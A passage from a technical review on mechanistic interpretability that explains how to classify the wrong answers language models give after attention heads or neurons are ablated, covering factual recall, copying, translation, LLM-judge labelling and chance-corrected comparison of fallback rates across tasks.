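| Guesswork | Real but obscure | Right type, and among the top three for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": "Russia" (it was Berlin) |
| Heuristic recall | Invented | Right type, among the top three for at least five wordings, and fits exactly one kind of shortcut | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of": "Canada" |
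| Exact recall | Real and well known | Correct, among the top three for at least five wordings, and fits no shortcut | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" |

A subject's popularity on Wikipedia is a rough measure of whether the model has memorised facts about it. The model cannot have memorised facts about an invented subject, so a confident answer about one must come from something other than memorised facts about that subject.

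Saynova and colleagues look for three kinds of shortcut. The first is overlap between the answer and the subject's name, as when the model places "Olre Hellspirit" in "Hell". The second is name bias, which they detect by asking the model to complete "[name] is a common name in the following country:" (or "city"). If the original prediction is among the top ten answers, the name alone could explain it, as with "Japan" for the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi. The third is prompt bias, which they detect by replacing the subject with a word such as "He", "She" or "It" and again checking whether the original prediction is among the top ten. Because "She has a citizenship of" doesn't identify the person, any country the model gives is a default for that wording.

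The filters miss some shortcuts. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects that matched none of the filters, and more than half of these predictions were about capitals, where the name filter doesn't apply.

#### Causal tracing

Saynova and colleagues then tested whether the four classes depend on different parts of the model. They used causal tracing, which has three steps. The researcher records the probability of the model's prediction, adds noise to the subject's embeddings so that the probability falls, and then restores one internal state at a time to its original value. The share of the lost probability that returns shows how much that state matters:

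recovered share = (p_restored − p_noised) / |p_original − p_noised|

For exact recall, the middle-layer MLP states at the subject's last token stood out clearly. Earlier researchers had located stored facts there. For guesswork and generic language modelling, late layers at the final position mattered most. For heuristic recall, no position was decisive. Results for the two Llama models were much the same.

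A mixture with about a third of each kind of fact completion again showed the peak at the subject, even though two thirds of the prompts were not exact recall. A study that selects prompts only by accuracy can therefore find a convincing recall circuit and still include many answers that don't depend on it. After the circuit is ablated, those answers will stay right, and the researcher may wrongly attribute this to self-repair.

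The noise step also gives some direct evidence of defaults. For 22 of the 1,209 facts, corrupting the subject made the original answer more likely, and 18 of these matched the prompt-bias filter. In one recurring pattern, "is affiliated with the religion of", the answer was always "Islam".

The pattern changed when Saynova and colleagues used low-probability predictions, and the final position mattered more. Some of the difference between classes may therefore reflect how confident the model was.

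### Adapting the four classes to ablated models

PRISM sorts the predictions of intact models, so it needs several changes before it can label outputs after an ablation. The simplest is to start with the exact-recall set. If the intact model answered "Canada" because of the prompt's wording, the same answer after the ablation doesn't show whether a recall circuit matters.

The filters should run on the intact model and should be stricter. A top-ten list is sensible for excluding doubtful facts, but it is too broad to use as a label. If an ablated model output one of 50 countries uniformly at random, 20% of its outputs would be on a list of ten of them. Using only the top answer would lower this to 2%.

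After ablation, a subject's popularity is no longer useful evidence of recall, because the model may be unable to retrieve facts even about well-known subjects. Consistency across wordings also becomes harder to interpret. If the default answer is "London" after "was born in" and "England" after "is originally from", an ablated model that always gave the default would switch between them, and PRISM's consistency test could class its answers as guesswork. The researcher should compare each output with the default for its own wording before treating inconsistency as a sign of guessing.

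PRISM also lacks labels for copying from another part of the prompt, a donor's answer and degradation. It puts "the" in its generic class whether the model is working normally or badly damaged. It discards predictions that fit several shortcuts at once, which a labelling study would have to keep and report as ties.

### Right subject, wrong relation

Even with these additions, some errors would have no good label. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained small one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. When the model is large enough, each subject's learned vector is approximately a sum of the answers to all the questions about it, and the MLP block selects the answer to the question asked. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, gave it new subject vectors that encoded entirely new facts, and found that it could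 retrieve many of them without further training. The MLP block had evidently learned to select answers rather than just memorise particular ones.

The researchers then made the vectors too small to hold 16 facts per subject without interference. In 78% to 84% of its errors, the model gave the answer to a different question about the same subject. A wrong answer chosen at random would be one of the subject's other 15 answers only 0.37% of the time (15 out of 4,095). Other errors came from crowding, in which the model gave either an answer that belonged to a subject with a similar vector or an answer whose vector was close to the right answer's. Together, the predicted kinds of error accounted for 84% to 89% of the total.

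The pattern depended on how the model stored the facts. When Ravfogel and colleagues froze the subjects' vectors at random values, the model had to store the facts in its other weights. At about the same accuracy, 57%, answers to the wrong question made up 39% of errors, compared with 84% when the vectors were trainable.

These models were too small rather than ablated, but the mechanism suggests what an ablation might do. Damage to the part that selects an answer should leave a choice among facts about the right subject, while damage to the subject's vector should make confusion with similar subjects more likely. Large language models may not store facts this way, and Ravfogel and colleagues leave the connection to those models' errors for future work. In one PRISM prediction, though, GPT-2 XL linked the invented Nina Schopenhauer to philosophy, probably through confusion with Arthur Schopenhauer.

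Neither kind of error is a frequency default, copying or noise. Both belong under "related but wrong", but recall needs a broader version of that label than the other tasks. In the toy model, every question draws on the same pool of answers, so an answer to the wrong question still has the right type. In ordinary language it often doesn't. "French" after "France has the capital city of" is the wrong type of word, and the general rules would treat it as a sign of damage. It is better to record two separate labels:

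- *Same subject, other relation*: a true fact about the subject that doesn't answer the question, such as "French".
- *Same relation, neighbouring subject*: the right answer for a similar subject, such as "Brussels" or "Madrid".

The second label needs to be limited to similar countries, because every capital is the right answer for some country. A researcher could list the five most similar countries for each subject in advance, using shared borders or similarity in an unrelated model. With 100 countries in the study, a wrong capital chosen at random would belong to one of those five about 5% of the time.

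### Lost facts and facts the model fails to reach

An ablated model may give a wrong answer because the fact is gone or because the model can no longer retrieve it. A prompt or later intervention might bring the fact back if the model has only lost access to it, but should not if the fact is gone.

#### Blocking attention to the subject

Saynova and colleagues used attention knockout to stop the final position in GPT-2 XL from attending to chosen words, nine layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell. The table gives approximate values for the layers where knockout caused the largest drop.

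| Class | Subject blocked | Other words blocked, early layers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristic recall | Little or no fall | 20% |
| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

This intervention leaves every weight that stores the fact in place, and the subject's own position still processes the fact. It only stops the final position from reading the result. A large fall therefore shows that the model depends on this route, but does not show whether an ablation elsewhere would destroy the fact.

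The results for heuristic recall are the most relevant to fallbacks. When Saynova and colleagues separated the two main shortcuts, blocking the subject made answers based on the name slightly less likely and answers based on the prompt's wording more likely. This fits the additive account, in which a default doesn't need the subject and can become more likely when the subject's influence disappears. However, the intact model was already making these predictions, and they were about invented people, so the experiment doesn't show how often the default becomes the top answer when the model knows the correct answer.

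#### Redundant paths

A model may also have several ways to retrieve the same fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only selected layers process "Angela Merkel" and gave the skipped layers values from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They searched for a set of layers that was enough for the model to answer "German", but no longer enough if any layer was removed.

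They tested 2,000 facts in each of two models. The main path averaged 5.9 steps in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the embedding as a step. When they let the search continue into later layers, they found another working path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended much deeper, on average around layer 14 in Llama, compared with layer 5 for the main path.

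Ablating the early layers of one path may therefore leave the answer intact, and even if the answer changes, the remaining layers may still be able to compute it. Hochman and colleagues say they don't know whether models use the alternative paths in normal operation. Their search found these paths by feeding layers inputs they would not usually receive, so the 80% figure measures what the layers can do under a carefully chosen intervention, and an ordinary ablation may not activate the paths.

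Overwriting the subject's representation after the end of the main path with the one for Bill Gates made the model fail to give the right answer in more than 99% of cases. This shows that the representation is necessary. But a wrong answer could be "English", which is right for Gates, so anyone labelling the outputs would first have to remove answers that are right for him.

#### Supplying the first token

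Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler test on intact models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They gave the model the first token of the right answer and let it complete the rest. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the gain depended on which token was supplied.

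The cue worked better when the model had already ranked the correct first token high. It fixed about two thirds of the errors in which that token had ranked second to fifth, but fewer than a third of those in which it had ranked below 1,000.

A first token also reveals part of the answer, so Sok and colleagues compared right and wrong starts matched for answer type and prior probability. Models continued the right starts with more confidence. The models' own sampled reasoning also corrected most of the errors that the cue corrected. Both results suggest that the models often had the fact but failed to start the answer.

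The same test could separate facts the model has lost after an ablation from facts it still has but can't retrieve, as long as the cue doesn't determine the answer. "Lumpur" almost always follows "Kuala", so completing "Kuala Lumpur" would show very little. "Port" is more useful because several capitals begin with it. If an ablated model continues "Mauritius has the capital city of Port" with "Louis", and the same prompt about Vanuatu with "Vila", it still has information about each country. If it gives "Louis" for both, the cue has probably prompted another default answer.

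#### Right answers inside the model

A researcher can also look for the answer before the last layer. The logit lens converts an intermediate state into scores for each token, as if the model ended at that layer. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Llama 3.2 3B on factual prompts in several languages. The model answered 21.3% of the prompts correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the right answer appeared in English around layer 21, but the model never output it in the language of the prompt.

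With a vector added to make its state more like its state during translation, the model correctly expressed 67.7% of these internal English answers, up from 39.6%. So in many of these errors, the model had retrieved the fact and failed at a later step. Lu and colleagues attribute the other 78.3% of errors to weak use of the mechanism that retrieves facts in English, but the absence of the English answer at these layers can't by itself show whether the model failed to retrieve the fact or never learned it.

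An ablation study keeps only facts that the intact model can output, which removes that last ambiguity. The ablated model's top token should keep its ordinary label, such as "frequency default", with the results of the cue and the logit lens stored next to it. For example, "London" can be a frequency default whether or not "Warsaw" was the top token ten layers earlier.

### Contrast prompts for recall

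To build recall prompts, the researcher first finds the default answer to each question and drops the facts for which it is right. The researcher can find defaults by running the intact model on a prompt such as "The country has the capital city of" and by separately counting answers in a corpus. This can remove many facts. Of the 1,209 correct completions that Saynova and colleagues checked, 355 (29%) matched their prompt-bias filter. The loss is smaller with a stricter definition. In a set of real-world facts that Ravfogel and colleagues used, always giving the most common answer was right 14% to 18% of the time.

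France is a risky choice for a test of capitals. On a prompt about England, the most important relation head that Chughtai and colleagues found promoted "Paris" second only to "London" among the capitals they list. An ablated model could easily lose all information about France and still output "Paris". Poland is safer if the model doesn't also favour "Warsaw" by default.

The second step is to add place names unrelated to the question, so that the prompt contains a city the model could copy. The table uses the prompt "Anna moved from Cairo to Lima. Poland has the capital city of".

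| Rule | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Right answer | Warsaw |
| Default for the question | London (assumed) |
| Nearest city | Lima |
| First city | Cairo |
| Nearest place name of any kind | Poland |
| Neighbouring subject | Berlin, Prague or another nearby capital |
| Same subject, other relation | Polish |
| Bigram | the (assumed) |

The added cities must not be the default answer or the capital of a neighbouring country. As with other contrast prompts, Cairo and Lima should swap places, and they should also be the right answers in prompts about Egypt and Peru.

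The researcher should also run each prompt without the first sentence. An ablated model might output "London" when there is no city to copy and "Lima" when the first sentence mentions Lima. The label "defaults to London" would then be accurate only for prompts that mention no other city. The researcher should exclude prompts that the intact model gets wrong, including any it gets wrong only because of the added sentence.

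### Stored facts and contradicting statements

Adding irrelevant cities to the prompt tests whether the model copies a place name that doesn't answer the question. A stronger test includes a false answer that the model could copy: "Lima is the capital of Poland. Anna lives in Cairo. Poland has the capital city of". The stored answer is "Warsaw", the stated answer is "Lima", the nearest city is "Cairo" and the default is still "London". As a related test for future work, Chughtai and colleagues suggest telling the model never to say "Paris" and then asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

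The false statement should use different words from the question. If both contained "Poland has the capital city of", the model could produce "Lima" by continuing the repeated phrase, without using the statement as information about Poland.

Here "Lima" isn't necessarily an error, since a model that relies on what the prompt tells it should give that answer. The useful quantity is how often an ablation changes the source of the answer. Among prompts on which the intact model gives the stored answer, the switch rate is:

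switch to prompt = (number that change from stored to stated answer) / (number with the stored answer before ablation)

The switch rate in the other direction uses the prompts on which the intact model gives the stated answer. Ablating heads that bring stored facts to the final position should raise the first rate, and ablating heads that copy from the false statement should raise the second. The experiments above didn't use prompts that contradict a stored fact, so they don't provide values for either rate.

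Suppose the intact model outputs "Warsaw" or another stored answer on 60 of 100 such prompts, and after the researcher ablates the subject heads, 42 of those 60 answers switch to the stated answer, 6 switch to the default and 12 stay the same. The rate of switching to the stated answer is 42/60, or 70%. If matched random ablations produce a rate of 10%, the chance-corrected rate is (0.70 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.67.

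A high switch rate still doesn't show that the ablation removed the stored fact, because it may only have weakened the fact enough for the model to follow the false statement instead. Running the ablated model on the same prompts without the false statement distinguishes the two cases. If it then outputs "Warsaw", the model can still access the fact. If it outputs "London", the model had already lost access to the fact, and the false statement only replaced the default answer.

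## Labelling longer outputs from copying, translation and reasoning tasks

The rules so far label one predicted token. When the task is to copy a sentence, translate it or solve a problem step by step, the ablated model produces a passage. An early mistake can change everything after it, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. One label may also not be enough to describe a passage that is right in one respect and wrong in another. For example, a translation can be faithful but in the wrong language. Matching rules can't cover every way to reword a sentence, so researchers often use a second language model, called a judge, to assign the labels.

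### How errors build up

Suppose a model copies each token correctly with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it copies all n tokens correctly is:

P(exact copy) = qⁿ

If a model copies each token correctly with probability q = 0.999, independently of the others, it copies the whole text without error 90% of the time for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and 2% for 4,000. If an ablation lowers q to 0.995, the rate for 1,000 tokens falls from 37% to below 1%, although the model still copies an average of 995 of every 1,000 tokens correctly.

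Teacher forcing avoids the build-up. The researcher supplies the correct text up to some point and looks only at the next token. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, use it to study sentence translation, and choose the point by comparing the model's predictions after a normal prompt c and a corrupted prompt c̃:

i* = argmax_i KL( p(· | c, y₁ ... yᵢ₋₁) ‖ p(· | c̃, y₁ ... yᵢ₋₁) )

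Here y is the correct translation, and i* is the position where the two predictions differ most. A fallback study could compare the intact and ablated models in the same way and apply the single-token rules at i*. Using the first token instead of i* often works about as well, although the choice of position matters more in smaller models. Teacher forcing hides what the model does after its first mistake, when it may recover or repeat one phrase endlessly.

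### Copying errors without ablation

Intact models make copying errors too. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings built from two symbols and to convert lists of 200 to 500 data points into Python lists. All three models failed on a substantial share of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%.

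Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned a copying rule that works only for certain lengths, but a small constant error rate per token would also make accuracy fall with length. Their other test is more convincing because it holds the length at 1,000. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols and flipped some symbols at random. The models copied the whole string correctly less often when more blocks were left unchanged.

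They conjecture that models mix two methods. A position-based method finds the k-th input symbol to write the k-th output symbol. A context-based method looks for an earlier place where the last few symbols also appear, and copies whatever came next. This second method fails when the same few symbols occur in many places. They found attention patterns of both kinds in small transformers they trained on the task, but didn't look inside the three large models.

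A model that jumps to the wrong occurrence of a repeated phrase may be making an ordinary error rather than one caused by the ablation. A researcher who ablates copying heads therefore needs to know how often the intact model makes such jumps, and should avoid test passages that repeat phrases.

### Copying the meaning instead of the words

Some ablated models stop copying a text word for word but still reproduce much of its meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found this after ablating induction heads, which help a model repeat text by finding where it appeared earlier and copying what followed.

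Researchers in one study separated two kinds of induction head by patching each head's output from a prompt with repeated text into one without the repetition. Token induction heads raise the probability of the next token, even in random text. Concept induction heads raise the probability of a later part of a word. For example, the tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". Patching in a concept induction head's output just before "w" makes "ax" more likely one step later, which suggests that the head carries the whole word.

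Feucht and colleagues then mean-ablated the top heads of each kind, using averages over 1,024 ordinary documents. Each test prompt listed ten words, followed by a second list of either the same words or their translations, synonyms or antonyms. The model had to supply the last item of the second list. Another version used random tokens instead of words.

Ablating token heads in Llama 2 7B destroyed its ability to copy random tokens, but it could still translate, give synonyms and antonyms, and copy English words as well as before. Ablating concept heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but did not affect either kind of copying. Evidently, either kind of head can copy ordinary words. Results were similar in two other models, but in Pythia 6.9B ablating token heads also harmed performance on the tasks that depend on meaning. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation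 for this, but suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others.

These accuracy results come from 1,024 prompts per task. The evidence for paraphrasing consists of examples. Feucht and colleagues gave each model a passage twice, ablated its top 32 token heads and let it continue:

| Model | Literary sentence | Python code | List of English words |
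|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Paraphrase | Shorter code that does something else | Sentences that use words from the list |
| Llama 3 8B | Paraphrase | Shorter code that does the same thing | The same words without their numbers |
| OLMo 2 7B | Paraphrase | Code that isn't equivalent | Lines such as "English to French" |
| Pythia 6.9B | Fluent sentence that loses much of the meaning | Faulty code | "English-French dictionary", over and over |

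The intact models copied the sentence exactly. With only 16 heads ablated and a longer opening, Pythia kept every word and moved just one phrase. Feucht and colleagues call 32 heads a sweet spot, because ablating that many changes the wording without stopping the copying altogether. The rewording may therefore occur only within a narrow range of ablated heads.

Even the better paraphrases aren't entirely faithful. The original begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". Llama 2 wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines", which omits "not without pleasure". OLMo wrote that the narrator had reread the lines, and left out the comments.

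A scheme with only the four basic labels would misdescribe these outputs. In Llama 2's version, "my" is a word from the prompt, and "on" is a common word after "comments". Labelled token by token, the sentence would look like a mixture of copying and frequency defaults, even though it keeps much of the source's meaning. It needs a separate label, such as "meaning copied, wording changed". To support that label, a researcher could compare each output with its own source and with randomly chosen other sources, then repeat both comparisons after ablating matched random heads.

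Unmasking probably explains the paraphrases, since concept heads work alongside token heads in the intact model. They also resemble errors in deep dyslexia, the reading disorder that Hinton and Shallice modelled. One patient read "canary" as "parrot". But Feucht and colleagues do not count the paraphrases, so their rate can't be compared with that of other fallbacks.

The word-list results depended heavily on the form of the test. In the scored version, where the second list already contains nine correct items, Pythia's accuracy at copying English words stayed relatively high. It copied none of the words when it had to write the whole list itself.

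### Wrong language or lost meaning

A translation has to be in the right language and preserve the meaning of the source. To find heads for each requirement, Lasnier and colleagues took prompts with five example translations and corrupted them in two ways. The first version had examples in assorted languages, and the second had unrelated sentences in the right language. Heads that restored the correct next token in the first version are language heads, and those that restored it in the second are translation heads. The two groups have little overlap.

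They then zeroed the top heads of each kind in Gemma 3 12B and asked it to translate between English and ten other languages, in both directions. Ablating as little as 1% of the heads had clear effects:

| Ablation | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Loses the target language, and quality collapses | Still writes English, and quality falls gradually |
| Translation heads | Repeats the source or translates badly, and quality falls gradually | Still writes English, and quality falls sharply |

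Ablating the same number of random heads did not have these effects. Lasnier and colleagues measured quality with standard scores and identified the output language with a classifier. They describe the other failures, including the repeated sources and sentences that switch between several languages, but don't count them.

They conclude that English is a strong default that language heads have to override. This is plausible, but English is either the source or the target in every translation direction they tested. An English output could be a default or a copy of the source when the source is English, and it is the correct language when the target is English. Translating from French into Arabic would separate these cases, because a copied source would be French and a default would be English.

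Feucht and colleagues also found that language and meaning can change separately. They took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translates another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of a different group of heads, which carry information about the task, changed the language but kept the word's meaning, though only for some language pairs.

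It makes sense to give each translation two labels, one for its language and one for its meaning, because a single quality score would not distinguish a translation in the wrong language from one with the wrong meaning.

### Bad grammar or bad reasoning

Answers to reasoning questions can also fail separately in grammar and in reasoning. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they zeroed the neurons most important for language tasks, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When they instead zeroed those most important for physical reasoning, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

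These opposite error profiles come from a single question, so they are only an illustration. To make the effect visible, the researchers zeroed the top 5% of neurons, compared with 0.1% in their main experiments. The larger ablation is much less selective. Replacing the top 5% of neurons with misleading values lowered accuracy by 43.0 points in the same domain and 16.6 points in other domains, compared with 18.3 and 2.0 points at 0.1%.

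The evidence on accuracy is much stronger. Across six models, ablating the top 0.1% of language neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on reasoning tasks by less than half a point. For physical-reasoning neurons, accuracy fell by 16.0 points on tasks within that domain and 4.1 points on tasks outside it. But these figures don't show whether the wrong answers had the error profiles in the example.

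### Counting failures with a judge

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) report counts in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*. They studied retrieval heads, which attend to a fact in a long text while the model copies it, and retrieval-transition heads, which attend to a word in one language while the model writes its equivalent in another.

On MMLU-ProX, a multiple-choice test in many languages, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 36.6% across five languages. Masking the top 25 retrieval heads lowered this to 28.8%, and masking the top 25 transition heads lowered it to 17.9%. Masking 25 random heads lowered the average by only half a point.

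Patel and colleagues then took the questions that the model had answered correctly before masking and wrongly after both kinds. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, sorted each wrong answer into loss of coherence (broken or repetitive text), failure to retrieve (fluent text with missing or wrong information) or other. The table gives the MMLU-ProX counts for the first two categories:

| Language | Questions | Retrieval heads: incoherent | Retrieval heads: failed retrieval | Transition heads: incoherent | Transition heads: failed retrieval |
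|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,454 | 150 | 1,269 | 446 | 997 |
| Chinese | 1,311 | 89 | 1,202 | 303 | 1,003 |
| German | 1,738 | 230 | 1,494 | 1,116 | 618 |
| Swahili | 890 | 749 | 141 | 824 | 66 |
| Afrikaans | 1,707 | 454 | 1,236 | 1,415 | 291 |

Overall, incoherent answers made up 24% of the failures after masking retrieval heads and 58% after masking transition heads. On MGSM, a set of maths problems, the counts were 20 and 50 out of 197.

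Masking transition heads also does more damage overall, which alone could make more answers incoherent. The Chinese results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In Chinese, the two kinds of masking lowered accuracy by similar amounts (10.8 and 11.8 points), but the share of incoherent answers was 7% in one case and 23% in the other.

The judge did not label failures after random masking, so there is no baseline for the mix of errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking 15 random heads lowered accuracy on Swahili maths problems by 19.6 points, while masking the top 15 retrieval heads had no effect. An unlucky random draw could explain this.

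The output of the masked heads is also unclear. Patel and colleagues replace all of a head's attention scores with the same large negative number and state that this brings its attention close to zero. But softmax depends only on differences between scores, so equal scores produce equal attention to every available position. If the code follows this formula, each masked head outputs an average over the text so far, which could cause some of the incoherence.

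### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled 50 of the answers blind, using the same instructions:

| Judge's label | Answers | Human: incoherent | Human: failed retrieval | Human: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Failed retrieval | 24 | 3 | 19 | 2 |
| Other | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The judge and the human agreed on 39 of the 50 answers, or 78%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.63. Patel and colleagues also report agreement on 37 of 40 answers (kappa 0.85) for the two main categories, but this leaves out the ten answers that either the judge or the human labelled "other".

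The disagreements matter because "failed retrieval" is so common in the full results. The human called 3 of the judge's 24 retrieval failures incoherent. We can estimate how many answers the human would have called incoherent in the whole set, where n_j is the number with judge's label j:

estimated share = (1/n) Σ_j n_j · P(human says incoherent | judge says j)

For English, the corrected estimate is 21% after masking retrieval heads (the judge's figure was 10%) and 36% after masking transition heads (the judge's figure was 31%). The correction reduces the gap between the head types from about 20 points to 15. It is rough because it depends heavily on three answers and assumes that the judge makes the same errors after both kinds of masking. There is probably still a difference between the head types, but the individual percentages are uncertain.

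With only one human annotator, we also can't tell how often two people would agree. The sample seems to include only Chinese and English answers, while the largest differences were in German and Afrikaans.

The judge's instructions may affect its labels. They include the model's original correct answer for comparison, and the fact that the wrong answer followed an intervention such as attention masking. They don't include the type of head, so this information is unlikely to explain the difference between the two types, but it could still make the judge more likely to label ordinary mistakes as damage. Mixing in wrong answers from the intact model and from random masking, without identifying them, would show how often this happens.

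"Failure to retrieve" is also a broad category. It is the closest label for a fluent answer with a faulty reasoning step, even if the model retrieved every fact it needed. "Fluent but wrong" would be a safer name. The judge must also choose one primary failure, so an answer that is both incoherent and factually wrong gets only one of those labels.

Patel and colleagues fixed the categories before running the judge, but probably after reading some of the outputs. One example in the judge's instructions, in which a model correctly calculates −9 and then can't find it among the options, closely matches an output they show from a masked model. By contrast, the judge in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) derives the error types from the outputs and then counts them.

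Open categories are better for discovering unexpected behaviour, such as paraphrasing. They then need testing on new outputs, including those from the controls, just as a matching rule does if it was added after seeing the outputs.

Automatic judges are least reliable on badly damaged text. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), one judge labelled 1.7% of the degenerate outputs harmful, while another labelled 98.3% of the same outputs harmful. Such text is therefore worth detecting first with a simple rule, such as a limit on the share of repeated phrases. That rule would catch Pythia's endless repetition of "English-French dictionary" without a judge.

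## Comparing fallback rates across tasks

An ablated model might copy the nearest name in one task, produce a verb that agrees with the nearest noun in another, and give the most common capital in a third. Comparing the percentages alone doesn't show which of these tendencies is strongest, because an ablation may cause many errors in one task and few in another, and a wrong answer is much more likely to match a heuristic by chance when there are only two possible answers.

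### Three rates that can disagree

Let n be the number of prompts that the intact model gets right, E the number of those that it gets wrong after the ablation, and c the number of these new errors that carry a given label. The label then has two simple rates:

share of prompts = c / n

share of new errors = c / E

The share of prompts equals the share of new errors multiplied by the error rate, E/n. It measures how often the fallback determines the output across all prompts, while the share of new errors measures how often it does so when the model makes a new error. In the chance-corrected rate from the section on baselines, (o − e) / (1 − e), o is the share of new errors and e is the share expected by chance.

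The ranking of two tasks can depend on which rate the researcher uses, as these invented results show:

| | Agreement: nearest noun | Recall: most common capital |
|---|---|---|
| New errors, as a share of prompts | 20% | 70% |
| Share of new errors with the label | 60% | 30% |
| Share of prompts with the label | 12% | 21% |
| Share of errors expected by chance | 50% | 2% |
| Chance-corrected rate | 0.20 | 0.29 |

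The agreement task has twice the fallback rate of the recall task when the rate is measured as a share of new errors, but the recall task has the higher rate on the other two measures. Guessing alone would produce a fallback rate of 50% in the agreement task. In the recall task, a random choice among 50 wrong capitals would match the most common one only 2% of the time.

The reversal holds only if the chance rates are right. If the most common capital also makes up 20% of the recall errors after matched random ablations, then e = 0.20 and the corrected rate for recall drops to 0.13. Agreement then has the higher corrected rate again, provided its chance rate stays at 50%. The researcher therefore has to estimate chance in the same way for every task, and should report the uncorrected rates too.

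### What to hold equal

Even a corrected rate is not comparable if the two ablations differ in more than the task.

The model matters most. Xu ablated heads that attend to the previous token and tested three models on the name task. Accuracy fell by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B but rose by 6 points in OLMo 1B and by 26 in OLMoE 1B-7B. A difference between the fallback rate for names in one of these models and the rate for recall in another could easily come from the models rather than the tasks. Averaging over models is also risky. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied five Pythia models and compared the size of a circuit with the share of its connections that recur in every test condition. The correlation was 0.96 across all the models together but averaged 0.01 within single models. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within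 each group.

The ablation method should be the same too, but mean ablation isn't really the same across tasks if each task has its own reference prompts. Ordinary text is the only reference set all three tasks can share, so it makes sense to run ablation with its average alongside the task-specific averages. The researcher also has to choose between ablating whole components and ablating single connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised a small circuit's accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest.

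It is harder to equalise the amount of damage. Removing the same number of components does not do the same harm in every task. When Xu ablated five random heads in Pythia 1B, accuracy fell by an average of 21.0 points on continuing sequences, 4.4 points on names, and not at all on picking a later year. (Xu drew the heads from the layers that mattered for each task, so the layers also differed.) Matching the tasks on accuracy lost has the opposite problem, because it requires ablations of different sizes. It also needs an adjustment for guessing:

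L = (a₀ − a) / (a₀ − g)

Here a₀ is the accuracy of the intact model, a is the accuracy after the ablation, and g is the accuracy of guessing. If accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, the model has lost 80% of its above-chance accuracy in a forced choice between two verbs, but about 40% in recall, where guessing is almost never right.

The number of candidate answers affects chance rates, as the example above shows, but using the same number in every task doesn't guarantee equal chance rates. Suppose a researcher scores four candidates in each task: the right answer and one wrong answer for each of three heuristics. Four names are all plausible after "gave a drink to", but some of the candidates in another task may be tokens that no version of the model would ever output. The matched random ablations are therefore still necessary.

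Token frequency cannot be the same across tasks, since "is" is far more common than the name of any capital city. Within each task, the researcher can choose right and wrong answers of similar frequency, so that a preference for common words doesn't look like copying. Even within a task, this matching has limits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* sorted nouns into bands by their frequency in the models' training text and tried to match word length across bands. The rarest band had no usable noun pairs for the agreement task, and the most common band could not be matched at all, so the main comparison used only three bands.

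### Curves over ablation strength

Ablating the same number of components in each task conflicts with matching the tasks on accuracy, so no single setting gives a fair comparison. If the number of components is the same, one task may lose nearly all its accuracy and another almost none. Matching accuracy instead may require an ablation four times as large in one task as in the other. It is better to vary the strength of the ablation and report the whole curve of fallback rates for each task. The strength can be varied by ablating more components in order of importance or by gradually mixing in the replacement value.

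The next table gives an invented example, with L as the measure of strength and chance-corrected rates in the other two columns.

| Above-chance accuracy lost | Names: nearest name | Recall: most common capital |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Names appear to have the stronger fallback under light ablations but the weaker one under heavy ablations, so researchers who tested only one would miss the reversal. The same plot should also show the loss on ordinary text. If that loss rises sharply between 50% and 75%, the falling rate for names probably means that degraded output has replaced copying.

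### Shared fallbacks and shared damage

Two tasks may show the same fallback after ablation because the two ablations removed the same components, not because the model has a general default. Experiments by Li and Subramani show how likely such overlap is.

The researchers studied six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, name identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of science exam questions. The models were two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. For each task, the researchers scored every component on 1,000 prompts and defined the circuit as the components that scored in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. They then set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

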